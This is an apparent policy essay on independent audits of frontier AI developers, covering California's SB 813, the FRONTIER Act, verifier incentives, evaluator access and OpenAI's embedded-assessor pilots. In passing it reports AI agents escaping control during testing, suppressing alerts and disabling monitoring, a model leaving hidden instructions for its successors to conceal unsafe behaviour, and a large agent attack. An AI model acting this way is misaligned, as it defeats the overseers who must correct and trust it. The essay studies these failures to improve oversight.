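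A government might require that no model give an amateur substantial help with a biological weapon, without specifying how to test for this. One verifier might use written questions, another might watch volunteers attempt harmless laboratory tasks with the model's help, and a third might find a cheaper test that predicts the laboratory results. The third could start using its method at once, whereas a regulator might need a year of consultation to change an official test.

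The argument about speed is good, because a law passed in 2024 that listed particular tests would by now require companies to run some that models have memorised or can recognise. It is less clear that competition would improve safety, because verifiers would compete for business from the companies they check. Those companies may value accurate tests, but they will also value quick ones that they expect to pass.

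### California's SB 813 and its lost liability shield

The first large test of the idea was California's SB 813. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the bill's source. Both houses passed the bill on 30 August 2026, and Governor Newsom signed it on 9 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). LawAI's essay, which appeared around the start of September, reported that the bill had failed. That was true only of the protection from lawsuits that the essay described, which had been removed from the bill months earlier.

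Senator McNerney introduced the bill in February 2025 as a measure on how long occupational therapists must keep patients' records, and replaced the text with his AI proposal a month later. The successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) record what happened to the shield after that. The changes are easiest to follow with the hypothetical example of a patient who sues a developer because she was injured by bad advice from a model that a licensed verifier had certified.

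- Under the version of March 2025, certification was an affirmative defence. If the developer proved that the model was certified when the patient was injured, it had a defence to liability.
- By May 2025 certification created only a rebuttable presumption. The court would assume that the developer had taken reasonable care, but the patient could win by proving that it hadn't.
- A Senate committee blocked the bill later that month. When McNerney revived it in January 2026, he removed the presumption.
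- Under the law that Newsom signed, an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A court can weigh it together with the other evidence.

The patient is much better off under the final version. Under the first, she could have lost the case because of a careless verifier she had no part in choosing.

A mid-2026 version of the bill would have created a state commission to write two sets of standards, one for minimum legal compliance and one for more advanced safety, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. The enacted law has no commission. By 1 January 2028 the Government Operations Agency must set criteria for IVOs, drawing on existing standards, and decide how to suspend or remove them. It must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

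Under California's SB 813, an independent verification organisation (IVO) is an AI auditor that the agency has recognised for its expertise in assessing risk. The company it assesses may pay it reasonable market rates, but the payment must not depend on the result. The IVO must not depend on that company for its management or operations. Every year it must tell the agency and the legislature about its methods and any change in funding relevant to its independence. This reporting partly makes up for AB 1405, which doesn't require auditors to list their sources of income. However, SB 813 doesn't require an IVO to send the state its findings about any developer.

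The law also states that no company has to hire an IVO. A developer might hire one to reassure customers or to have something to show a court. But legislators removed the shield, which was the provision most likely to harm injured people and also the main reason for developers to take part. Without it, the reward is fairly small, and many developers may decide that the scrutiny isn't worth it.

### The FRONTIER Act and the other states

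Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress on 23 July 2026. It would require the largest AI developers to retain licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs), which would audit how the developers manage risk and report to federal overseers. The bill grew out of a June discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have required audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

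The draft ran into trouble because it would also have stopped states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. The new bill raises a similar problem for Illinois. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). If Congress passed it before 2028, a federal system of licensed verifiers could replace the Illinois audit before anyone had carried one out.

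A senior OpenAI executive has endorsed the plan for mandatory outside review, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Representative Sam Liccardo told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates already support third-party auditing. Developers may sincerely want better oversight and may also prefer one federal system to several state ones. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined package could reach a vote in December. In mid-November, Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* still described the proposal as under debate.

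Two other states have taken smaller steps. Connecticut passed a law in spring 2026 creating a multi-year pilot in which its consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs. LawAI reports that an IVO's certification would help a company in court without shielding it completely, which is closer to the 2025 versions of SB 813 than to the law California adopted. Virginia has asked a state commission to study the idea.

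### Would developers pick the most lenient verifier?

LawAI objects that under these schemes developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them. A verifier that failed a model, or delayed its launch by a month, might lose the client to a more lenient competitor. LawAI would rather require developers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers risk their own money on the assessment.

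In a statement welcoming the FRONTIER Act, Fathom (2026) answered that the bill holds companies and verifiers to one public standard, "the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk". The government can revoke the licence of a verifier whose work "does not hold up in the field". A verifier that sold easy approvals would therefore risk its whole business.

How well this works depends on how likely the government is to notice. Let *g* be the extra income a verifier earns each year by being lenient, *V* the value of its licence, and *q* the chance each year that the government discovers the leniency and revokes the licence. A verifier that cares only about money will stay strict if

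*q* × *V* > *g*

Suppose a verifier earns an extra $2 million a year by being lenient, and its licence is worth $20 million. Being lenient is then unprofitable only if the chance of losing the licence is above 10% a year. If the government waits for a disaster to expose bad work, and the chance of one is 1% a year, the verifier's expected loss is only $200,000 a year, a tenth of what it gains. Catastrophes are rare even when nobody is careful, so a verifier could be lenient for many years before one exposed its work.

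The government could deter leniency much more effectively by checking the verifiers' work directly. If it repeated a quarter of their assessments and caught half of the lenient ones among them, *q* would be 12.5% and the expected loss $2.5 million, enough to make leniency unprofitable on average. Real verifiers also care about their reputations and about safety, so they may need less deterrence than this. But the government would need staff who understand frontier models to repeat the assessments, and the case for IVOs starts from the premise that governments lack such staff. It would still need fewer of them than if it examined every developer itself, which is probably the best defence of the scheme.

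Fathom's reply is therefore only partly convincing. The government can revoke a verifier's licence, but somebody still has to find out that the verifier deserves to lose it. Fathom itself wants the bill to give officials more tools to make companies close gaps in their safeguards early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

### Evidence in California's suit against OpenAI

An evaluator's findings can also reach a public authority as evidence in a lawsuit. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta said the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. The state accuses the company of misleading the public about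 safety and creating a public nuisance.

Most of the evidence described in press accounts came from OpenAI. The company told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, 2026). Bonta also relies on OpenAI's disclosure that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

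Neither these accounts nor Reuters' mentions an outside evaluator's report among the state's evidence. Some of the allegations may still be based on evaluators' work. The complaint's figure of about 700 agents in the attack also appeared in METR's investigation in August. Reuters also reports that AI companies disclosed some other breakouts only after independent researchers had discovered them.

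OpenAI has made more public use of the outside reports than the state has. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that publishing "detailed technical and independent reports" was one of the steps the company had taken since the attack. OpenAI is thus using a report that METR wrote to explain what went wrong as part of its case that it behaves responsibly.

The state is asking for court orders on how OpenAI develops and tests its models. It also wants the defendants to give up any profits from misconduct and to each pay $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two named OpenAI entities would owe $400,000 in total, and the orders could then matter far more than the penalties. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

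Once California has designated its first independent verification organizations (IVOs), a developer sued over harm could offer an IVO's audit as evidence that it took care. The plaintiff would presumably ask who chose the IVO and what the developer let it see.

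## Access, time and control over what is published

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer still needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, its computers to run large tests and sometimes its approval to publish. METR refuses payment from developers, but it acknowledged in a disclosure quoted by NPR that its "work with nonpublic models" and its free use of companies' products "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies."

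Suppose a nonprofit evaluator, funded by donations, tests unreleased models from three developers and publishes a harsh report about one of them. That developer gives it one week with the next model instead of three and cites a tight launch schedule, which may be true. The evaluator's next report covers less, its best researcher leaves for an organisation with better access, and its donors start to question whether their money is well spent. If the director foresees this while editing the harsh report, she may soften a paragraph even though nobody has offered her money.

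Developers have an incentive to restrict access, because evaluators cannot report on records they have not seen. A developer that lets evaluators in risks a damaging report that a more secretive rival avoids. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the law should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. That would remove the advantage of secrecy, since every developer would have to give the same degree of access.

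### What each kind of access can support

A developer can truthfully say it gave an evaluator "access" whether it supplied a login to its public chatbot or the records of an entire training run, but these two kinds of access support very different claims.

| Kind of access | What an evaluator can show with it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| **Public interface** | How the released product behaved in the tests | What the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards |
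| **Version without safeguards** | Whether the underlying model has a dangerous ability | How well the safeguards contain that ability |
| **Reasoning text** (the working a model writes before it answers) | Whether the model wrote down a plan to deceive, or remarked that it was in a test | Anything the model did not write down |
| **Model internals** (the weights, and the numbers the model computes as it runs) | Whether the model has abilities or information that its answers conceal | How it will behave in situations nobody tried |
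| **Training records** | When a behaviour first appeared and whether training rewarded it | Whether the records are complete |
| **Documents** | Whether the company's decisions matched its written rules | Whether staff really worked as the documents describe |
| **Staff** | How people make decisions in practice, and which records exist | Whether one person's recollection is accurate |

An evaluator often needs access to two versions of a model. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests the biological capabilities of models, asks developers for one version as close as possible to the one they will release and another without safety filters or safety training. Suppose the unprotected version answers 80 of 100 difficult laboratory questions and the protected one answers three. The evaluator then knows that public safety depends almost entirely on the safeguards, so a reliable way around them would be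 a serious problem.

Training records can show whether a good score on a safety test is evidence that a model is safe. For example, some evaluators test whether a model resists being switched off. A developer could train its model to pass that particular test, and the model would then look safe to anyone who ran it. John Steidley of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, has said that only training data and evaluation logs can reveal such training, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*.

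Training records can also reveal misconduct that the finished model no longer shows. While training GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI found that the model had begun leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. OpenAI published this finding itself, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

Some claims have little to do with how the model scores. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. If a developer says it would catch a model tampering with its successor, an evaluator has to find out whether the company's monitors cover every place the model runs and how staff respond to an alarm. The evaluator needs documents and conversations with staff to learn this, because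 prompting the model won't reveal it.

More access can sometimes make a developer look better. An outside evaluator may see a model break a rule without knowing that a fault in the test environment made the rule impossible to follow. With access to the developer's engineers, the evaluator could find this out in minutes.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At each higher level, the auditor has access to more information, takes less on trust and examines more of the company.

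At AAL-1, an auditor relies heavily on information from the company and draws conclusions mainly about one system. If a developer claimed that none of its models had tried to sabotage its safety research, the auditor might test the newest model for a tendency to sabotage and accept the company's own list of past incidents. Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 the peak of practice as of January 2026 and recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI generally.

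AAL-2 requires the auditor to see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at its risks. The auditor might draw its own sample of internal logs, interview the people who respond to alarms and ask whether any team runs models outside the monitoring system. The paper recommends this level as a near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art.

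An auditor working at AAL-3 would make still fewer assumptions. It would want evidence that the logs are complete before sampling them. At AAL-4, the auditor must be able to rule out significant deception by the company. It would have to show that nobody altered the logs or kept a model out of the company's records, even if senior managers had tried to deceive it.

Brundage and colleagues say AAL-3 and AAL-4 are "not yet technically and organizationally feasible", and they want developers, governments and donors to fund research and early trials. One technical difficulty is that some information is too sensitive to give an auditor directly. They suggest an AI system could summarise or analyse it instead, but the auditor would then need a reason to trust its output. It is also hard to prove that a developer isn't hiding anything. The developer could train a model on undisclosed chips, so an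 auditor would need its own way to account for the company's computing power. Even in Google's secure-enclave trial, with one small model and a willing developer, the parties couldn't inspect all the code.

The organisational difficulties may be just as hard to resolve. The paper calls for auditors with expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, and a single organisation may not have all of it. It also notes that findings can become misleading within days or weeks as a developer changes its systems, so the auditor would need to combine periodic reviews with continuous monitoring. A developer would have to give outsiders access to nearly all its operations for as long as the arrangement lasted.

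The scale would be useful even if no audit went beyond AAL-2. A hospital that reads "AAL-1" on a report would know not to treat a short test of one model as an assessment of the company that made it.

### AEF-1 and SecureBio's four days with GPT-6 Astra

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, covers the conditions an evaluator works under, whereas the AALs rate how much confidence an audit deserves. Several organisations have adopted AEF-1 voluntarily. It includes questions about those conditions and about conflicts of interest, and readers can use the answers to judge a report.

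SecureBio, which helped to write AEF-1, has published its own rules for meeting it:

- **Access.** It reports which versions of the model it had, and says publicly if its access was insufficient.
- **Conflicts of interest.** It sometimes asks companies to cover the cost of an assessment but never lets funding depend on the results, and it discloses the funding or the lack of it.
- **Autonomy.** It chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and the write-up.
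- **Transparency.** It describes the tests, the settings, the results and the period of access.
- **Sensitive information.** It removes dangerous biological details and protected intellectual property, but developers may not redact results to hide poor performance or an unfavourable finding.

SecureBio goes beyond AEF-1 in some respects. It keeps a set of tasks that it shares with nobody, and gives developers only summary statistics, so that they can't work out which questions to train on. When results are suitable for release, it also publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's, so that the developer can't take a finding out of context.

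SecureBio did not get enough time to evaluate GPT-6 Astra, despite good rules. According to the AEF-1 disclosure that NPR described, OpenAI agreed to give it five business days before the public release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and then received only four business days, or six calendar days. AEF-1 notes that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

An evaluator with four days might connect the model to its tests on the first day, run them on the second and read the transcripts on the third. It might then find that the model refused some tasks it could have done, as happened when researchers ran the Cybench hacking tasks. To measure the model's real ability, the evaluator would have to change the setup, rerun the tests and read the new transcripts, all on the last day. With 20 days, it could repeat that cycle several times.

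Lack of time weakens a reassuring result much more than an alarming one. If an evaluator shows in four days that a model can help design a dangerous experiment, the shortness of the test is no reason to dismiss the finding. If the evaluator finds nothing, the model may be harmless, or the evaluator may have stopped too soon. A developer that wants outsiders to trust a reassuring result should therefore want the evaluator to have plenty of time.

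Dave Kasten, head of policy at Palisade Research, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release, and he expects this to get worse. When AISI couldn't test the final safeguards on GPT-5.5, OpenAI pointed instead to its own external red-teaming campaigns. According to Transformer, OpenAI said these campaigns had confirmed that the safeguards blocked all verified high-severity attempts to get around the cyber protections.

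AEF-1 did not lengthen SecureBio's test, and SecureBio apparently did not violate the standard by accepting less than 20 days, since 20 days is only what evaluations "often" need. But the standard did give outsiders a figure they could use to criticize the test's length. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the forum, told NPR that transparency in the field is "quite poor overall right now", and most short tests presumably draw no criticism because nobody discloses their length.

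### Two reviews inside OpenAI in the summer of 2026

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack was an early test of what outsiders can do inside an AI developer. Mother Jones reports that the team of three at first had only two days at OpenAI. OpenAI later invited them back twice, for a total of six days on site.

A rough calculation shows why six days is very little. If three people each read 200 transcripts a day, they get through 3,600. Suppose the misconduct they are looking for appears in one transcript out of 10,000, and they choose transcripts at random. Their chance of seeing even one example is

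1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^3,600 ≈ 0.30

or about 30%. The investigators acknowledged that the volume of material had forced them to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers." One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that these agents often missed key details or reached wrong or overconfident conclusions. The team still produced a detailed public account, which is more than outsiders would otherwise have had. But Mother Jones has a point when it says that this was not a complete study.

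METR and Redwood Research carried out a separate exercise at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. According to a Reuters report carried by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, each organisation sent one researcher. The two had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and they worked on company devices that "never left the premises".

The researchers found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood said they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received the full 61-page report. METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The summary appeared on 22 October. Unlike in some of their earlier evaluations, METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.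 They said they expected more transparency in future.

Keeping most of the 61 pages private was reasonable, because a detailed list of security weaknesses would help attackers. The rule about disclosing redactions is harder to defend, because an evaluator can say "OpenAI removed some of our evidence, and readers should trust our second conclusion less" without helping attackers.

Suppose an evaluator reports that a model refused 98 of 100 requests for help with a toxin, but that the developer ran the test with a filter it will leave out of the cheaper version. If the developer then removes the remark about the filter as confidential product information, the remaining text is true but badly misleading. Readers could at least be cautious if they knew that something was missing.

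### The November agreements

OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with its embedded assessors dealt with some of these problems. The terms differed by organisation, and Goodfire's work was largely advisory. Terms for the other three appear in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and OpenAI's post, which thezvi quotes at length.

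| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Length** | Four months, with a team of six | Not reported | Six weeks from early December |
| **Scope** | Whether models try to subvert the controls on them or their successors, and whether OpenAI could detect it | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on scope | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's post-training tests of alignment |
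| **Payment** | Not reported; Apollo usually charges a market price | None, under METR's general policy | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| **Approval of evaluators' staff** | Not reported | Not reported | OpenAI reviews and approves them |
| **Contact with employees** | Employees OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest names | Not reported | Researchers OpenAI has approved |
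| **Redaction** | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| **Publication** | Two public reports, with an account of how limits affected them | Public findings after redaction | A public report on released models only, with an account of how limits affected it |
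| **Appeal** | Not reported | Not reported | OpenAI's executives, then a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

Transluce published the fullest terms. OpenAI will let it read raw reasoning text, some unpublished tests, many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, and documents that set out OpenAI's safety case (its argument that a system is safe enough). Transluce can ask for more as it goes, and OpenAI decides whether to agree. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, which gives OpenAI a reason to refuse sparingly.

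The agreement also seriously restricts what Transluce can publish. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. The public will therefore learn only about models that outsiders can already test to some extent. Developers have a commercial reason for this restriction, since results on an unreleased model could reveal its abilities to competitors. But Apollo's case for embedded evaluation is that some of the worst risks may arise while a model is still internal. Transluce does not say whether it could publish the results if OpenAI later released the model.

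The committee will get the complete, unredacted findings, so at least one body above OpenAI's management will read the results on internal models. But the committee is part of the foundation that oversees the company, and it has no duty to a regulator or the public to act on the findings.

Transluce calls the pilot a first step and says its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access." OpenAI says it and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with an assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would cover more models and examine how test results inform decisions to release them. Transluce's six weeks end in mid-January at the earliest, so in early December its report was still weeks away.

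METR will have more freedom within a narrower scope. It can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within one training run, using a sample of intermediate versions of the model, records of the model's actions and monitoring records. In October METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour by a developer's models, and OpenAI admits in a footnote that the agreed scope is "less expansive". METR had also wanted to examine internal incidents, and gave the Hugging Face attack as an example. If METR finds nothing wrong in the selected run, that will provide little evidence about OpenAI's other runs and won't answer METR's original question.

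OpenAI has usually stressed freedom of method when describing outside tests. In *strengthening safety with external testing*, it says it treats such work as open-ended testing in which outside teams apply their own methods. This freedom is valuable, but OpenAI controls the evaluators' access, which limits the conclusions they can reach even with complete freedom of method.

### OpenAI's reasons and the critics' case

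OpenAI says it worked out its procedures with the assessors' help, to balance deep access against security, confidentiality and the independence of the work. Lama Ahmad, who leads its assurance work, said OpenAI was giving assessors deep access to "some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use", according to Boise State Public Radio. Reuters reported in October that developers fear embedded evaluators could carry trade secrets to a rival. This fear is reasonable when the same few organisations work inside several competing companies.

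OpenAI also makes a fair point that embedded evaluation has no settled standards yet. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code does not define what that means in practice. In a post quoted by ITPro, OpenAI said that November's agreements were only the first phase. It argues that some questions need long on-site work with sensitive systems, while others need only a released model or public documents.

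Critics reply that Altman had already promised "employee-like access", and that an OpenAI employee who studies safety doesn't work like this. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Thezvi adds that none of the four projects checks whether the company follows its own safety practices, which was supposed to be the embedded evaluators' main job. Mother Jones objects that an independent investigation would not leave OpenAI with the final say over much of what the investigation covers.

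OpenAI's security argument is strong for some of these restrictions, such as company devices, background checks and the removal of trade secrets from a public report. Slack access is a harder case than the critics suggest, because the messages would expose commercial plans and staff members' private remarks along with evidence about safety. Searching only the relevant teams' channels might be a sensible compromise. But security can't justify excluding the question of whether OpenAI keeps its own promises, because an evaluator could answer it mostly from records of decisions and dates, which are much less valuable to a thief than model weights or training code.

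The scope matters most because Altman promised it on 12 September, and OpenAI now cites the programme in support of a different commitment, the White House accord. Thezvi thinks the assessments plausibly satisfy the accord, and notes that OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention Altman's pledge.

### Three dismissals, and why evaluators need to talk to staff

Shortly before announcing the programme, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. According to thezvi, which takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified, the stated reason was that they had inappropriately shared information while collaborating with outsiders on safety. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI шукає загрози у власному ШІ* says they were dismissed for passing confidential information to evaluators at METR. All three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, and one of them, Tomek Korbak, had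 been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside investigators.

The researchers say OpenAI was backing away from its promise. Mikita Balesni wrote that the week he left, he saw outside auditors negotiating with the company over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why these talks were happening when Altman had already promised continued, employee-like access, and "Nobody had a good answer". Korbak called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back." All three say the November arrangements make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to.

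Both accounts can be true. A company may enforce a valid confidentiality rule against people who broke it and also give outsiders less than it promised. Outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair without knowing what the researchers shared and what OpenAI had permitted them to share. Other employees must decide how to behave without knowing this either, and Thezvi thinks the dismissals may discourage them from speaking to assessors. That seems likely whether or not the dismissals were fair.

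That would be a loss, because employees tell evaluators what to ask for. Von Arx says that employees "help you find your blind spots." Suppose an assessor requests OpenAI's records of safety incidents and receives a complete, accurate list, but an engineer knows that her team keeps near misses in a separate spreadsheet because they don't meet the company's definition of an incident. The assessor won't know to request the spreadsheet unless someone mentions it.

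Apollo's agreement makes such a conversation difficult. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people it has not yet approved. OpenAI may well agree, but the request also reveals who wants to talk, which may deter an employee with something unwelcome to report.

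Apollo may not publish information even from approved conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that her team reran a safety test until the model passed. Apollo could publish this if it found the earlier runs in the logs. If the logs were outside its agreed scope, it would need OpenAI to confirm the claim. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so publicly and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

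There is a good argument for a rule like this, because employees can be mistaken and a false rumour in an independent report would be hard to correct. An ordinary auditor would also look for documents before relying on one person's word, but would normally expect to be able to demand them. OpenAI, however, may withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable, but OpenAI itself decides what that rules out, so Apollo may not always be able to tell whether it has kept to the agreement.

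According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo said on or before 4 December that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot so much that Apollo might be unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users or whether its safeguards would detect it. Apollo's research head, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI saw the job as covering only "one part of one model's training." Researchers at Nightingale shared the concern. Apollo still plans to publish its reports and kept the right to describe the limits on its work. If Apollo reports that it could not reach a conclusion, the lack of a bad finding would not be evidence that the models are safe.

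## Money, staff and business ties between evaluators and developers

An evaluator with good access and the right to publish may still be too lenient with a developer that pays it, might one day hire its staff or already employs their friends. This can happen without anyone lying, because an evaluation involves many decisions that could reasonably go either way.

Suppose an evaluator reads 200 transcripts to find out how often a model lies about its work. In two, the model clearly lied. In ten others, it claimed to have finished a task when it hadn't, but it may have been mistaken. Counting only the clear cases gives a rate of 1%, while counting all twelve gives 6%. A careful person could defend either answer. An evaluator who likes the developer's staff and hopes for another contract will probably find the innocent explanation slightly more convincing each time, and will sincerely believe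 the result. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, warn that such ties can weaken scrutiny without outright fraud, and say that research on financial auditing has found a systematic bias towards conclusions that suit management.

### Four threats to independence

The international code of ethics for accountants lists five threats to an auditor's independence. Self-review, in which an auditor judges its own earlier work, is one of them. The other four concern the auditor's interests and relationships:

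- Self-interest: a financial or other interest could improperly influence the auditor's judgement. A researcher might own shares in the developer whose model she is testing.
- Advocacy: the auditor promotes a client's position so strongly that it can no longer judge the client objectively. A consultancy might sell a developer's model to hospitals and then have to assess whether the model is safe.
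- Familiarity: a long or close relationship makes the auditor too sympathetic to the client, or too ready to accept its work. An evaluator who has lunch with the developer's safety team every day may accept its explanation of an odd result without asking for the logs.
- Intimidation: real or perceived pressure deters the auditor from acting objectively. A developer might hint that a harsh report will cost the evaluator its access to the next model.

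One relationship can create several of these threats. An evaluator that depends on a single developer for most of its income has a financial interest in pleasing that developer, will probably get to know its staff well, and has good reason to take even a hint of pressure from it seriously.

### DeAngelo's argument about future income

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that financial independence depends on more than whether the evaluator takes payment. He said an auditor also has to ask, if the report is unfavourable, "Is my business going to dry up?"

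The accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo analysed this problem in *Auditor Independence, 'Low Balling', and Disclosure Regulation* (1981). A new auditor has to spend time learning how a company works, and the company has to spend time explaining itself. The existing auditor can then do next year's audit for less than a rival could, so it can charge somewhat more than the work costs and still keep the client. Audit firms know this, so they compete for new clients by offering the first audit at a loss.

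DeAngelo argued that an auditor's reason to keep quiet is the profit it expects from the client in future years, which it will lose if an honest report drives the client away. Critics of the practice thought the cheap first audit itself compromised the auditor. She replied that the auditor has already borne the cost of that audit and can't recover it by staying silent later.

The argument fits frontier AI well, because an evaluator may need weeks to pass security checks, learn a developer's internal tools and find out which records matter. A competitor would have to do the same, so the existing evaluator has a valuable advantage to protect.

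A simple calculation shows how strong the incentive can be. The formula is a simplification of DeAngelo's argument, and the numbers are invented. Let *p* be the chance that an adverse report loses the client, *π* the yearly profit from that client, *r* the discount rate (how much less a dollar is worth if it arrives a year later), *q* the chance that someone exposes the evaluator's silence, and *L* the loss if that happens. A yearly profit that continues indefinitely is worth

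*π*/(1 + *r*) + *π*/(1 + *r*)^2 + … = *π*/*r*

today. An evaluator that cares only about money will therefore keep quiet if

*p* × *π*/*r* > *q* × *L*

If *p* = 0.5, *π* = $2 million, *r* = 10%, *q* = 5% and *L* = $50 million, the client's future business is worth $20 million, and silence is worth half of that, or $10 million. The expected cost of silence is 5% of $50 million, or $2.5 million. Speaking up would be more profitable only if the chance of exposure rose above 20% or the loss rose above $200 million.

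The result depends heavily on how long the relationship is likely to last. If both sides knew it would end in three years, the future profit would be worth only about $5 million today. Half of that is slightly less than $2.5 million, so staying silent would no longer be profitable.

DeAngelo's *Auditor Size and Audit Quality*, also from 1981, argued that large audit firms have more reason to be honest because exposure can cost them their other clients. This incentive is weaker in frontier AI, where there are few clients. Suppose each developer is worth $20 million to an evaluator, and silence carries a 5% chance of exposure, which would drive all the other clients away. Each additional client then adds $1 million to the expected cost of silence. The evaluator would need more than ten other clients before honesty became the more profitable choice, but only six companies signed the White House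 accord.

The chance of exposure may also be well below 5%, because most of the evidence stays inside the developer and readers of the published report can't tell what the evaluator left out. An employee might reveal it, but according to CNBC, Mikita Balesni, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that their phones would be searched for messages to third parties. OpenAI disputes the researchers' account of why it dismissed them.

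The calculation leaves out conscience, which probably matters a great deal in a field that many people join because they worry about AI. But it shows that an evaluator can have a strong financial reason to keep quiet even without a bribe.

### Continued access instead of profit

A nonprofit evaluator earns no profit, but *π* can stand for anything valuable it gets each year from good relations with a developer. If donors give it an extra $2 million a year because it can test one company's unreleased models, losing that access would cost it as much as losing $2 million in annual profit, so staying silent is again worth $10 million to it.

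However, a nonprofit may have more to lose from exposure. Suppose it raises $30 million a year and its donors would all leave if they learned that it had hidden a bad finding. At a 10% discount rate, those donations are worth $300 million, so a 5% chance of exposure means that staying silent has an expected cost of $15 million. Reporting the finding is then more profitable, because the donors are paying for independence. But if the chance of exposure is only 1%, the expected cost falls to $3 million and staying silent is more profitable.

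Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes a relationship in which an evaluator mainly stands to gain or lose access. Anthropic is sorting its outside evaluators into three tiers. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish, while those in the upper two can publish without it, subject to limited redactions. In October, SecureBio was in the lowest tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the review.

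SecureBio has to write its review knowing that Anthropic, the company it is assessing, will decide whether to give it a better position. A trial period is a normal way to build trust, and nothing suggests that Anthropic will reward a favourable review. Reuters also noted experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who carries out these reviews. A developer can therefore influence evaluators who want a contract but don't yet have one.

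### Accenture's business with Anthropic

On 9 December 2025 Anthropic and Accenture announced a partnership to sell AI services to large organisations. Accenture would train about 30,000 staff on Claude, Anthropic's model, and make Anthropic's coding tool available to tens of thousands of its developers. The two companies formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, launched a joint product to help technology executives measure the benefits of AI coding, and agreed to invest together in a centre inside Accenture for designing new services. They first targeted heavily regulated customers such as banks, hospitals and governments.

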